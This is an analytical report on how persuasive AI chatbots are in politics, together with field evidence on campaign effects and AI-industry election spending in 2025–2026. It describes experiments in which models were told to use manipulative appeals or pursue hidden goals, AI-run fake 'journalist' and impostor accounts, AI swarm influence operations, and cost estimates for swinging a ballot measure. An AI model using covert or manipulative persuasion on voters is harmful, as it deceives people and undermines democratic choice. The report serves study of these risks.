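False claims don't seem to persuade people more than true ones. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive, and its measured effect was slightly lower. A model that produces many claims quickly probably gets more of them wrong. In the 2026 study, accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about the same amount of persuasion, so a campaign would lose little by checking its facts if it could keep the same number of claims. People would be slow to check 37 claims in every conversation, but a campaign could approve a fixed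 set of claims in advance and have the model use only those.

### Voters before real elections

The experiments above asked British participants about policy. Hause Lin and colleagues tested AI persuasion about candidates in a study that *Nature* published in December 2025. A chatbot argued for one of the two main candidates before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. The 2,306 American participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to the publisher's press release, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). They exchanged three rounds of messages with a model instructed to stay respectful and factual and to adapt its arguments to each person's stated preferences.

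A pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris, and a pro-Trump chatbot moved potential Harris voters 2.3 points towards Donald Trump, according to a co-author quoted in Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*. These effects are roughly four times that of traditional advertising in the 2016 and 2020 campaigns. In Canada (more than 1,500 participants) and Poland (more than 2,100), the effects were about three times the American ones. The Star's *Studies* (2025), an AFP report, gives shifts of up to 10 points among opposition supporters in those two countries. The American effects may have been smaller because voters had firmer views of two very famous candidates, though the study design can't confirm this.

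Facts again accounted for much of the persuasive effect. When the researchers stopped the model from citing facts and data, the effect fell by more than half in Canada and by 78% in Poland. Chen, Kalla and Le object that such a ban might make a model worse in general, so the drop may overstate how much the facts contributed. In all three countries, the chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than the others, even though all had the same instructions to be truthful.

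The most relevant test for the opening example took place in Massachusetts, where chatbots argued about a ballot initiative to legalise psychedelic drugs. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary in the same issue of *Nature*, reports that the effect reached double digits. The test was small, and is apparently the one with about 500 people that Scientific American mentions as producing the largest shift. Opinions on ballot measures plausibly move more easily than opinions on presidential candidates, because ballot measures have no party label and many voters know little about them. An initiative on safety audits and data-centre electricity would be at least as unfamiliar as one on psychedelics, so either campaign might find voters similarly easy to persuade.

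### Comparing public models, and a developer's own test

Chen, Kalla and Le provide the best evidence on how much public models differ in persuasiveness. Their measure, which differs slightly from the persuasive effect, is how much a chatbot increased the share of people who supported its position, compared with a control group. In November 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised that share by 18.7 percentage points, GPT-5 by 15.6, Gemini 3 by 14.7 and Grok 4 by 11.8. All the participants initially disagreed with the chatbot. Most of the margins of error overlap when the researchers pool the issues, but on the minimum wage alone Claude's lead over Grok was clear.

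The instructions mattered as much as the choice of model. Half the conversations used a plain instruction to persuade, and half used the instruction that had worked best in 2025, which was to rely on information. With the plain instruction, GPT-5 gained 20.4 points and Claude gained 17.4. With the information instruction, GPT-5 gained 11.0 and Claude gained 20.3. The two models' best results were therefore about equal, and Claude's overall lead came partly from averaging in an instruction that suited GPT-5 badly. A customer who spends a week testing instructions might gain more than a developer who uses a newer model with a bad instruction.

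In the November round, the public models did the task in all but one conversation, in which Claude set out both sides of the argument instead of pushing one. This supports the view that a model without refusals adds little to an honest campaign, at least on the minimum wage or college tuition.

The public models did well against campaign advertising. On tuition for illegal immigrants, chatbots raised support by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video advertisement. But the video lasted 30 to 60 seconds and the chat ran to about seven exchanges, so participants gave the chatbot far more attention. For the minimum wage, a technical fault left the human video blank, and the researchers had to use an estimate from an earlier study.

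Google DeepMind has published a test of its own company's model, Gemini 3 Pro, in which Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. The experiments covered public policy, finance and health. The control group read cards with one-sided arguments. In a third of cases, the researchers instructed the model to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt. In another third, they gave it a hidden goal without that instruction and told it not to deceive.

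On public policy, both versions beat the cards at strengthening people's views, reversing them and getting people to agree to sign a petition. Neither clearly beat the cards at getting people to give up part of a bonus for a cause. The version that the researchers told to manipulate used manipulative techniques in 30.3% of its replies, compared with 8.8% for the other, but it was no better at changing views on policy. This suggests that a developer gains little on an issue campaign by removing a model's restraints on manipulation. The manipulative version was better, however, at strengthening people's investment preferences. Results in India differed from those in the other two countries on most measures, so a company's findings in one country may not carry over to voters in another.

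Google had already published some of these results in the model's documentation, which shows that a developer can measure how persuasive its own model is and could do so before outsiders have access. A company could use the same set-up to pick the most effective arguments for a campaign. But the experiments didn't include a rival model, so they don't show whether Gemini 3 Pro was more persuasive than the models competitors were selling at the time.

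### Actions, and how long the change lasts

Changing someone's rating of a policy is easier than getting them to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measures both on a range of political topics and finds sizeable effects on behaviour, such as signing petitions. Hackenburg and colleagues summarise that work as showing that effects on opinion and behaviour can be uncorrelated, and that the fact-heavy conversations that change opinions best are less effective at prompting action. A model trained to move survey ratings might therefore be poor at getting supporters to vote.

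The fourth experiment of the 2026 study compared AI with professional canvassers at raising real money. After a text conversation, each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers, from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity, increased the average gift by 6.6 pence over the control group. Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain what each donation achieves, increased it by 21.3 pence. Canvassers normally speak to people face to face, so the text format may have put them at a disadvantage. Giving away part of a small bonus is also easier than taking time off to vote.

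The effects fade over time. One month after the 2025 conversations, between 36% and 42% of the change remained. In the American part of the *Nature* study, about a third remained after a month. In the 2026 study's follow-up after 5 to 10 months, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who answered, and the human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The donation effect had also disappeared after about four and a half months, when participants received a new bonus and another chance to give.

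The AI's advantage over people therefore shrank to about 1.5 points. One model's advantage over another would presumably start smaller and shrink too. This decay is another reason a head start matters most just before a vote. Repeated conversations might sustain the effect, but the study did not test this.

### Gaps in the evidence

All the participants had signed up to take surveys, usually for pay, and people who would never do that may be harder to persuade. In most of these conversations, the participant also heard only one side. In a real ballot campaign, voters would get messages from the union and the company in the same week, and the two effects would presumably partly cancel out.

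The conversations took place in text between strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test speech or face-to-face conversation, and they note that a friend or a doctor might persuade better than any AI. They also turned off copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human messages. Staff in a real texting operation can paste in prepared answers, so the AI's lead over an organised human team may be smaller than 5 points.

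Persuasion may also depend on whether people trust the model. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT tried over three rounds to move people from economic misconceptions toward the view economists share. It was less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased. Voters might react the same way if they learned that a chatbot arguing against an AI safety measure belonged to an AI company. A developer that campaigned openly could then lose some of its model's persuasive advantage, which would give it a reason to hide its involvement.

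None of these experiments compared an unreleased model with the best public models of its time, and none recorded an actual vote. The comparison between models would be easy to run, because the developer has its own unreleased model, can buy access to its rivals' public ones, and can use the testing protocols that Akbulut and colleagues have published. With a few thousand participants, a company could learn before a campaign started whether its model was ahead by half a point or by five points.

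## Field evidence on whether persuasion changes votes

A lead of half a point or five points in a survey affects an election only if voters receive the message and vote differently. Political scientists study this with field experiments, in which a real campaign contacts a random selection of voters and researchers compare their votes with those of voters the campaign did not contact.

*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) pools 40 studies of American campaigns and adds nine original ones. The studies cover mail, phone calls, doorstep canvassing and advertising. The table gives the average change in vote share, in percentage points, among people the campaigns reached.

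| Election and timing of contact | Average effect (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| General election, last two months | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| General election, earlier, measured at once | 2.13 | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| General election, earlier, measured later | −0.59 | −2.52 to 1.35 |
| Primary | 4.51 | −1.40 to 10.42 |
| Ballot measure | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |

Campaign contact in the last two months before a general election changes about one vote in 800 on the best estimate, and about one in 175 on the most optimistic. Earlier contact seemed to persuade people when researchers asked them straight away, but the change didn't last. In one of the pooled studies, television advertising shifted support by 5.4 points at first and by −0.2 points, effectively zero, later.

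Kalla and Broockman also ran their own studies of canvassing, where a campaign worker talks to the voter face to face. They worked with the organisation Working America in 2015 and 2016, and nearly all of their general-election results were also around zero. This makes it less likely that leaflets and adverts had little effect simply because voters ignored them. Poor canvassing doesn't explain the results, since the same organisation had changed minds in a 2015 primary and a 2015 special election.

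Kalla and Broockman's explanation is that most Americans vote by party in general elections. By the last weeks of the campaign they have already heard the arguments, and few of them hold views that would pull them towards the other side.

This makes a head start less valuable in candidate races, because six weeks of sole access to a model in September and October would fall in the period when contact hardly changes votes. The studies predate persuasive chatbots, though, and Kalla and Broockman left open the possibility that campaigns could find better messages. The chatbot that moved likely Trump voters a few points towards Harris in a 2024 experiment might be an example, but its participants had agreed to have the conversation, and the researchers measured their stated preferences rather than their votes.

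### Ballots without a party label

Ballot measures have no party label, so other information is more useful to voters. Twelve of the 23 ballot-measure estimates that Kalla and Broockman pooled come from a single mailing, which resembles the policy team's plan to send forty mailers.

In 2008 a political committee called Defend Oregon took a side on twelve statewide ballot measures and mailed one or two printed voting guides to most households in the state. Rogers and Middleton (2012), in *Are Ballot Initiative Outcomes Influenced by the Campaigns of Independent Groups?*, selected 700 precincts with about 321,000 voters and randomly assigned 500 to receive guides and 200 to receive none. They compared official election results, so they didn't depend on what people told pollsters.

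The guides shifted votes on ten of the twelve measures, by 1.6 to 2.8 points each, according to Kalla and Broockman. The other two measures were uncontested, and the guides gave them little space. Neither turnout nor the number of people who left a measure blank changed, so the guides must have changed how people voted. Rogers and Middleton estimate that two of the measures that failed would have passed without the guides.

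The Oregon committee supported four ballot measures and opposed eight, and it moved votes in both directions, although some earlier researchers had argued that campaign money can defeat a measure but can't pass one. A developer could therefore expect similar results whether it campaigned against an audit requirement or for a law it liked.

The committee also used a commercial voter database to match its guides to households. Homes marked as conservative got a guide about government waste and taxes, moderate homes got one designed to look even-handed, and progressive homes got one that named progressive partners. This took only paper, postage and 2008 data. Seven donors, who gave between $600,000 and $5.3 million each, supplied 80% of the committee's budget that year, and a large AI developer could match those sums.

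A company's mailers might be less effective than the Oregon guides. Voters have more reason to keep a guide that helps them fill in the whole ballot than a leaflet about one measure from a company with an interest in the result.

Primaries, in which candidates of the same party compete for its nomination, also lack a party cue, but the evidence there is weak. The average effect is 4.5 points, but small studies account for much of it. In one of them, the candidate knocked on doors in person, and the estimated effect was 42 points, with a confidence interval from 5 to 80. The two most precise studies found effects of 0.4 points for automated calls and 1.4 points for mail.

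### What one persuaded voter costs

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, estimated the cost of persuading someone by chatbot and by advertisement. In their first survey experiment, a chat with a Claude model and a video of a teacher had about the same effect. Both raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by about 13 points immediately, and support was still about 5 points higher five weeks later. They then estimated the cost of getting people to watch or chat, partly by running their own adverts on Meta's platforms.

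| Method | Cost per contact | Cost per persuaded voter | Estimated limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advert that viewers can't skip | $0.05 | $100 | 21,000 votes from a month-long campaign |
| Chat, recruited by a Meta advert | $3.68 | $74 | Not estimated |
| Chat, recruited by a Meta advert offering $1 | $2.64 | $53 | 57,000 votes if half of US adults saw the advert |
| Chat with members of a paid survey panel | $2.39 | $48 | 5,500 votes from the whole US panel |

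The chatbot looks cheaper than video adverts, but that depends on how much of each survey effect carries over to real life. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts this about video adverts and used the lowest answer, 1%, but assumed that the whole chatbot effect carries over. With the experts' median answer of 14%, adverts would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, and the YouTube campaign would gain about 294,000 votes instead of 21,000. Chen and colleagues also used a price per view at least six times the one Google quotes, because political consultants told them that election-year prices were much higher.

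Newer chatbots have since been more persuasive than a campaign video on the same tuition question, which would lower the cost of persuading by chat. But "persuaded" in these estimates means that someone's opinion of a policy changed in a survey, and not everyone whose opinion changes will vote accordingly.

The model accounts for very little of the cost. In the Meta test, computing came to about 5 cents per conversation, and the other $3.63 paid for adverts to recruit people. A developer that runs its own model for free would save about 1%. It would save more with a model that persuaded 10% more of the people it talked to, which would cut the cost per voter from $74 to about $67. A recruitment advert that got 10% more people to start a chat would save nearly as much, and anyone can write one with a public model.

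### How campaigns have used AI

Texting is the best-documented use of AI in campaigns. Hackenburg and colleagues note that political campaigns send billions of text messages each election cycle, and that some now reportedly let an AI carry on the conversation. Their sources include a case study by the company Convos of a Wisconsin Supreme Court election. The only detailed figures come from Vector Political, the Democratic texting firm, and they cover how many people replied, not how anyone voted. The studies of ordinary campaign texting that Hackenburg and colleagues cite measured whether people voted, not whom they voted for.

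Some uses of AI were deceptive. In *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) mention deepfakes, realistic fake recordings or images made with AI, in the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan and India. But the predicted wave of AI manipulation didn't decide that year's elections, according to *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay's (2025) review of the evidence for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They think politicians' willingness to lie mattered far more. They conclude that campaigns made limited use of AI to target individual voters, with limited effect. Their review came out in July 2025, before AI texting in the midterms and the strongest experimental results.

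Campaigns tested messages and audiences on real voters long before chatbots. In 2016 Working America ran large experiments early in the race to find out which kinds of voters responded to its canvassers, then concentrated on those voters. Kalla and Broockman report that in one state this gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than targeting by polls, experience and intuition. The method worked only in some elections, and few organisations can afford experiments on that scale.

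AI can help a campaign write drafts quickly, but the campaign still has to find out which ones work. Chen and colleagues point out that people's impressions of a message's persuasiveness rarely match its measured effect, and that campaign professionals are poor at predicting which messages will work. They criticise OpenAI for relying mainly on such impressions when it assessed o1's persuasion risk. If the policy team had its model write 200 mailers and picked the ones that read best, it would be guessing which ones persuade voters. A model that could predict voters' reactions better than professionals do would be valuable, and a developer could test for this ability by comparing the model's predictions with the results of survey experiments.

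Small differences between messages are almost impossible to detect in real elections. The Oregon experiment covered 18% of the state's electorate, and its margins of error were still about one point either way on most measures. An experiment of that size couldn't distinguish a mailer that moves 2.0% of voters from one that moves 2.2%. A developer could use its new model in a campaign, see the election result, and still not know whether the model had made any difference.

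### Reach and attention

Simon and Altay argue that attention limits mass persuasion more than message quality does. Political messages compete for people's limited time with sport, entertainment and other campaigns' messages. Candidates and interest groups spent more than $15 billion in the 2024 US election cycle, so one more leaflet or video adds little. People also mostly choose to read sources they already agree with.

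In one very large experiment, researchers showed 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political adverts each over eight months, and found only small effects on turnout. In another, researchers removed political adverts from participants' Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election. This didn't detectably change what participants knew about politics, how they felt about the candidates or whether they voted.

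But people who saw 754 adverts must have been exposed to the message, as were the voters who spoke to Working America's canvassers. So in a general election, even messages that reach people rarely change their votes. Attention matters more in contests where voters are still open to argument. Simon and Altay accept that AI-written material could have more influence where few other messages are circulating, and an obscure ballot measure on data-centre audits could be such a case. In Oregon, the guides got voters' attention by arriving in nearly every letterbox just as people needed to decide.

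Schroeder and colleagues think AI will remove some of the old limits on influence operations. Their example is the Russian operation on Twitter in 2016, which had no measurable effect on opinions or turnout and in which 1% of users saw 70% of the content. It relied on human workers, used blunt messages and was slow to change its approach. A swarm of AI personas could run around the clock, join online communities and test millions of variations on a message. Their paper is a warning and doesn't report an experiment. They also accept that a swarm can't improve without measurable feedback. Clicks and replies provide plenty of it, but they may be a poor guide to votes, which a campaign sees only once, after it is over.

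Automation also doesn't give voters more time. It makes sending a message almost free, but sending was already the cheap part of the Meta test. Heavy use could annoy people too. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) describes an experiment in which people in the United States and the United Kingdom imagined that a campaigner or an AI chatbot had contacted them to change their opinion. The price per conversation doesn't account for any resentment the contact causes.

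### A ballot measure decided by two points

Suppose the measure in the opening example is heading for a win by 51% to 49%, with 10 million votes cast. The gap is 200,000 votes. Each person who switches sides narrows it by two votes, so the company needs about 100,000 people to switch.

Hackenburg and colleagues measured an immediate effect of 12.9 points, of which 1.9 points remained months later. If the share of people who switch their vote equals the change in agreement, which is probably generous, the company needs about 775,000 conversations to switch 100,000 votes at 12.9 points (100,000 ÷ 0.129) and about 5.3 million at 1.9 points.

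At the experiments' median length of 14 minutes, 5.3 million conversations would take about 1.2 million hours of voters' time, and the smaller number of conversations would take about 181,000 hours. Only 5.1 million people support the measure in this example, so at the lower effect the company couldn't win even by talking to each of them once.

Getting people to talk would be the hard part. At Vector Political's rate of one conversation for every 86 texts, 775,000 conversations would take about 66 million texts, or more than six for every voter in the state. The larger number of conversations would take about 450 million texts. The Meta advert that offered $1 got one real conversation for every 113 people who saw it. If all 10 million voters saw it, about 88,000 would chat and about 11,400 would switch, roughly a ninth of the number the company needs.

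Printed guides might change enough votes. If a mailing worked as well as Oregon's and moved 2% of all voters, 200,000 people would switch, twice as many as the company needs. The guides are much less persuasive per person than a chatbot, but nearly everybody gets one.

If the unreleased model made each method a tenth more effective than the best public model would, the chats would gain about 1,100 more votes and the mailing about 20,000. Twenty thousand switched votes would change the result only if the margin were under 0.4 points. Some elections are that close, but a company can rarely identify them in advance.

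### When a better model would matter

Timing matters a great deal for ballot measures, because a campaign needs almost seven times as many conversations once the effect has faded. Contact close to the vote worked in the ballot-measure experiments but did almost nothing in general elections. One campaign's exclusive use of a new model in October is therefore more of a concern for a close ballot measure than for a Senate race.

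A company with its own popular chatbot wouldn't need to pay people to talk to it. Simon and Altay cite a 2024 survey in which 7% of people used generative AI for news and information about politics. If 7% of the 10 million voters asked one company's chatbot about the measure, and it argued the company's side as effectively as the models did in the experiments, about 90,000 people would switch, nearly enough to change the result. It is unlikely that they would all use the same company's chatbot and stay for a long argument, but the calculation shows that control of a widely used product could matter more than sole access to a better model.

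Good testing could also gain a campaign more votes than a better model would. Working America gained 5.6 votes per 100 conversations by using experiments to change whom its canvassers talked to. In the example above, a model that is 10% more persuasive gains about 1.3 per 100, even assuming, generously, that changed opinions become changed votes. An AI developer has the money and staff to run such experiments, but so does any well-funded campaign.

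## How companies have used money and their own products in elections

AI companies and their backers have already spent heavily on elections, mostly on advertising. In the 2026 midterm elections for Congress, they paid for television spots, text messages and direct mail, as other donors do. Companies in other industries have also campaigned through their own apps. Both methods are better documented than the use of an exclusive model, so they make a useful comparison.

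### Two networks with opposite aims

Leading the Future, the larger network by number of races, launched in August 2025. According to *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025), its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the AI search company Perplexity. They wanted light regulation and opposed a "patchwork" of state laws. They modeled the network on Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that supported friendly candidates in both parties in 2024 and attacked unfriendly ones. Leading the Future has an arm for each party, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans.

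*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Public First launched a few months later to counter it. Public First wants stronger safeguards, and Anthropic is its best-known backer. It also has an arm for each party, and its parent is a nonprofit called Public First Action. An article reposted by Rep. Lieu's office notes that both sides accept some guardrails and want to protect children online, and that they differ most on whether one federal standard should override state laws.

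| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Largest known backers | Andreessen Horowitz, $50 million; Greg and Anna Brockman, $25 million | Anthropic, about $40 million to the parent nonprofit |
| Total spending in press reports | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Independent expenditures in federal records | $37.3 million (22 November) | $23.3 million (22 October) |
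| Backed candidates who won | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), filed with the Federal Election Commission (FEC), lists $25 million from Andreessen Horowitz in 2025, $12.5 million each from Greg and Anna Brockman, and $100,000 from Perplexity. The group's next report lists another $25 million from Andreessen Horowitz. Neither report lists a donation from OpenAI.

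The two spending totals for Leading the Future differ by $17 million. The press figures and the win counts come from a syndicated report on NDTV Profit, written when two of the network's races were still undecided. The lower figure comes from Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page in a tracker that Molly White built from FEC records. It counts only independent expenditures in federal races, which leaves out issue advertising, overheads and state elections, such as the race for governor of Florida, where the network spent over $2 million. The excluded spending could explain the difference, but neither source breaks it down.

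Public First's own total is about $40 million higher than the $23.3 million in Citation Needed's *Public First*. That page dates from two weeks before the election, so late spending might explain some of the gap. Late spending explains little on the Republican side, where the network's arm went from $7.4 million in October to $7.88 million on 1 December, according to Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026).

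The conditions Anthropic put on its donation may explain more. Scripps News reported in September that Public First Action had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, and Sledge notes that Anthropic barred the use of its money on elections. That leaves about $40 million from other donors, plus whatever people gave directly to the super PACs. To reach $63 million in midterm spending, the network must have raised a lot more in the last weeks or counted public-education work toward the total.

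The condition also limits the network less than it seems to. Suppose a nonprofit has $10 million and plans to split it equally between public education and elections. If a company then gives $5 million for education only, the nonprofit can move its own education money to elections. Defending Our Values, the Republican arm, had raised $8.41 million by the end of September, and $7.94 million of that came from Public First Action. A voter who looked up the super PAC would have found the nonprofit's name but not the names of most of the nonprofit's donors.

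Some Anthropic employees gave directly to the super PACs, with no such condition. Citation Needed lists $3.15 million from six employees, including $1 million from the chief executive, Dario Amodei.

*The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an anonymous tracker with data to June 2026, lists separate Meta committees for state races in Texas and Illinois and a dormant one holding $45 million. If the tracker is right, Meta put more corporate money into super PACs than either OpenAI or Anthropic, though much of it was unspent.

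Even so, Fairshake and Elon Musk, who owns an AI developer himself, outspent the AI networks. According to NDTV Profit, Fairshake spent $166 million and Musk spent more than $445 million.

### The Alex Bores primary

The two networks fought hardest over the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan, on 23 June 2026. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier models. Leading the Future made him its first big target. In an early advertisement, it argued that laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules", according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026).

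Think Big spent about $8.2 million against Bores. Reports of the spending for him range from $13.2 million to $19 million because they count different groups. FEC records show $13.2 million from Public First's Democratic arm, and press reports round the network's total up to $15 million. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives $19 million for all the super PACs that wanted stricter AI rules. These included at least two outside Public First, You Can Push Back and Dream NYC, which had spent about $2.5 million between them by early June, according to Transformer's *NY House District 12 Primary*.

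Bores therefore had more than twice as much AI money behind him as against him, but he lost to Micah Lasher, who won with 39% of the vote. Lasher told both companies, "I won’t be taking my cues from either of you". He had also campaigned on AI safety and promised to pursue much the same regulation as Bores.

The race doesn't show whether the attack worked or whether the money on both sides was wasted. Lasher was the favourite and had $10 million of help from Michael Bloomberg, the city's former mayor. There is also no control group, because nobody randomly assigned voters to see the advertisements. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* recounts that in March each side shared a private poll with a reporter, and that the two polls differed sharply on whether the advertisements were influencing voters. Michigan Public thought the main effect of all the advertising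 was to make Bores better known in a crowded field, which would mean that the attacks partly helped him.

The race may have mattered more to other politicians than to voters. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal. Leading the Future warns legislators that they will face a well-funded opponent if they write AI laws without the industry, and Public First promises them money if they do so anyway. The signal can work even if the advertisements persuade nobody, as long as legislators believe they do.

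The primary also hurt Leading the Future's fundraising. Brockman had planned to give it a second $25 million but withdrew after strong objections from OpenAI employees, according to NDTV Profit. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor it had named, said through a spokesperson that he wouldn't give again. OpenAI's employees had some influence here because the donation was public, and they could hardly have objected to political work they didn't know about.

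### Safe seats and a lost Senate race

Leading the Future had 41 wins out of 48 and Public First had 10 out of 17, but these records are hard to compare because the two networks chose different kinds of races. Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, who would have won anyway, and a donor can reach a high success rate this way without changing any results.

It did so after the primaries, when it had plenty of money left. *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (Axios, 2026) reports that the super PAC still held $31.5 million at the end of June, after passing $20 million to its two arms. It then spent only about $10 million on the general election and finished with just over $20 million (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Sledge's analysis of FEC records, published five days before the vote, found that only 5% of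 the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The campaign-finance and industry observers he interviewed thought the networks had noticed how unpopular AI had become.

The main exception was the Senate race in South Carolina. American Mission and a new committee, Building the Future, spent about $5 million on the Republican, Darline Graham, in a state that Donald Trump won by 18 points in 2024. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. On the same day, voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures, by Stan's count.

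This fits the field experiments, in which late contact hardly changed how people voted in general elections. But it is one race in a good year for Democrats, and Graham might have lost by more without the money. The South Carolina race is better evidence that money can't easily overcome an unpopular cause than that advertising has no effect.

Winning candidates also don't always vote the way their donors hope. Byron Donalds, the Florida candidate for governor, won with Leading the Future's help and came out in favour of state AI laws that its funders oppose. Public First can point to two new members of Congress, Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener of California, who had each written a major state AI law. Both held their views on AI before any super PAC helped them, so in their case the money may have changed who sits in Congress without changing any member's views.

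### Build American AI

Leading the Future does part of its work through Build American AI, a nonprofit that can run issue advertising without naming its donors. According to NOTUS, the nonprofit only has to report its total fundraising to the tax authorities once a year. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that the nonprofit and the super PAC ran a $10 million campaign in 2025 for a federal law that would override state AI laws.

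Some of its work was covert. In May 2026 the journalist Taylor Lorenz reported in WIRED that marketing agencies were offering influencers deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video to spread Build American AI's message that China's progress in AI threatens Americans. She knew because an agency had offered her money too. The newsletter Obsolete covers her story and two findings by the Midas Project, which monitors the AI industry.

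The first finding was that a contractor for Build American AI used AI "journalists" to attack critics of the industry. Leading the Future replied that an outside vendor had used the platform without its knowledge and that it had ended the vendor's contract. The second finding was a set of anonymous accounts on X. One, "Doomers are dumb", mocked people who worry about AI. Another, "John Doomer", posed as one of them and posted violent language and a picture of an assault rifle. Build American AI later admitted that one of its outside vendors was behind several such accounts.

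Neither finding shows that the material changed anyone's opinion, and the group blamed a vendor both times. But both cases involve concealment that makes influence illegitimate, whichever model wrote the text. They also show how a campaign can lose track of its own methods. An account that pretends to be an extreme opponent works only if readers don't know who runs it, and a chain of nonprofit, contractor and subcontractor makes the operator easy to hide and hard to trace.

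The super PACs' payments were also hard to trace. In a complaint to the FEC in May, the Campaign Legal Center alleged that Think Big and American Mission had each sent more than 90% of their spending to two Delaware companies that were registered on the same day and used mail centres as their addresses. Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) puts the sum at over $10 million. The allegation concerns the records that outsiders would use to find out who made an advertisement and how.

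### OpenAI's statement and its critics

In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, published on 1 June 2026, OpenAI said that it had given nothing to any super PAC, candidate or campaign and had no employee-funded political committee. It said that Brockman and his wife supported Leading the Future in a personal capacity, and that OpenAI neither directed the network's activities nor had "visibility into their operations". It also criticised astroturfing, or disguising a paid campaign as a grassroots one.

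The super PAC's filings list the Brockmans as donors and not OpenAI, which supports the claim about donations. Critics dispute the claim about influence. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, advised on setting up Leading the Future and its affiliates. OpenAI has confirmed part of this, saying that he was consulted in 2025 and has no current involvement. In May, Nathan Leamer, the executive director of Build American AI, texted a Transformer reporter that OpenAI was one of four entities funding his project. He later wrote that "the corporate funders all have a say".

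OpenAI and Leading the Future denied this. Leading the Future's spokesman said no part of the network had ever received money from OpenAI, and OpenAI said the Brockmans had not donated to Build American AI either. Leamer may have been conflating Brockman with OpenAI, which would fit how people in Washington talk about the network. But the nonprofit doesn't publish its donors, so outsiders can't check who is right.

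A personal donation can be useful to a company, which can disown the gift when it causes trouble and let politicians assume a connection when that helps. Obsolete quotes the reporter Teddy Schleifer as saying that with such donations "you can have it both ways". Brockman told WIRED that his political donations served OpenAI's mission, but not all of the company's employees shared his politics. By early June, OpenAI staff had made 21 donations to Bores, totaling $57,500.

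Anthropic, by contrast, gave in its own name, with a published condition on how the nonprofit could use the money. This makes the donation easier to see and criticise, but the nonprofit keeps most of its other donors secret. Citation Needed also notes that critics suspect the policies Anthropic supports would help its business.

OpenAI's statement doesn't mention ballot measures by name. Five months earlier, the company and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, had announced a joint proposal for a California ballot measure on child safety and chatbots, which merged two competing drafts. This is closer to the audit measure example than any super PAC donation is, because OpenAI was helping to write a law about its own products for voters to decide on.

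OpenAI also said that its employees may advise candidates and campaigns in their own time. It did not say in that statement whether they may use the company's internal models for this work, which would turn personal advice into in-house political use of those models.

### Campaigning through the product

A company with a popular app can speak to its users directly and doesn't have to buy advertising to do it.

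Facebook produced the best measurement of what a company can achieve by using its own product in an election. On the day of the 2010 congressional elections, it showed about 60 million adult users in the United States a message encouraging them to vote, with a link to find their polling place, an "I Voted" button and pictures of friends who had already clicked it. A randomly chosen 1% of users saw the same message without the friends' pictures, and another 1% saw no message. Robert Bond and colleagues matched about 6 million users to public voting records and published the study in *Nature* in 2012.

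People who saw the message with their friends' pictures were 0.39 percentage points more likely to vote than people who saw nothing. The message without the pictures had no effect on actual turnout. The researchers estimated that the experiment produced 340,000 extra votes, about 60,000 directly and 280,000 through friends who passed the encouragement on. The indirect estimate depends more on assumptions about how behaviour spreads through a network.

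The message was visible and supported no party, but users didn't know they were part of a Facebook experiment. The results appeared almost two years later. Nothing suggests that Facebook favoured a side. But a platform could change the balance of turnout by showing such a message mainly in districts that leaned one way, and no single user would notice, because each sees only their own screen.

Uber and Lyft openly used their apps to campaign for their own interests. In 2020, they and other ride and delivery companies contributed more than $200 million to the campaign for Proposition 22, a California ballot measure that let them keep treating drivers as contractors instead of employees. Uber warned riders in its app that prices and waiting times could rise if the measure failed, and urged its drivers to support it. Some drivers sued, arguing that the messages pressured them, but a judge declined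 to stop the messages before the vote.

The measure passed with nearly 59% of the vote. There was no control group that didn't get the messages, so nobody can separate their effect from that of the $200 million. Riders who saw the warning in Uber's app at least knew that it came from Uber.

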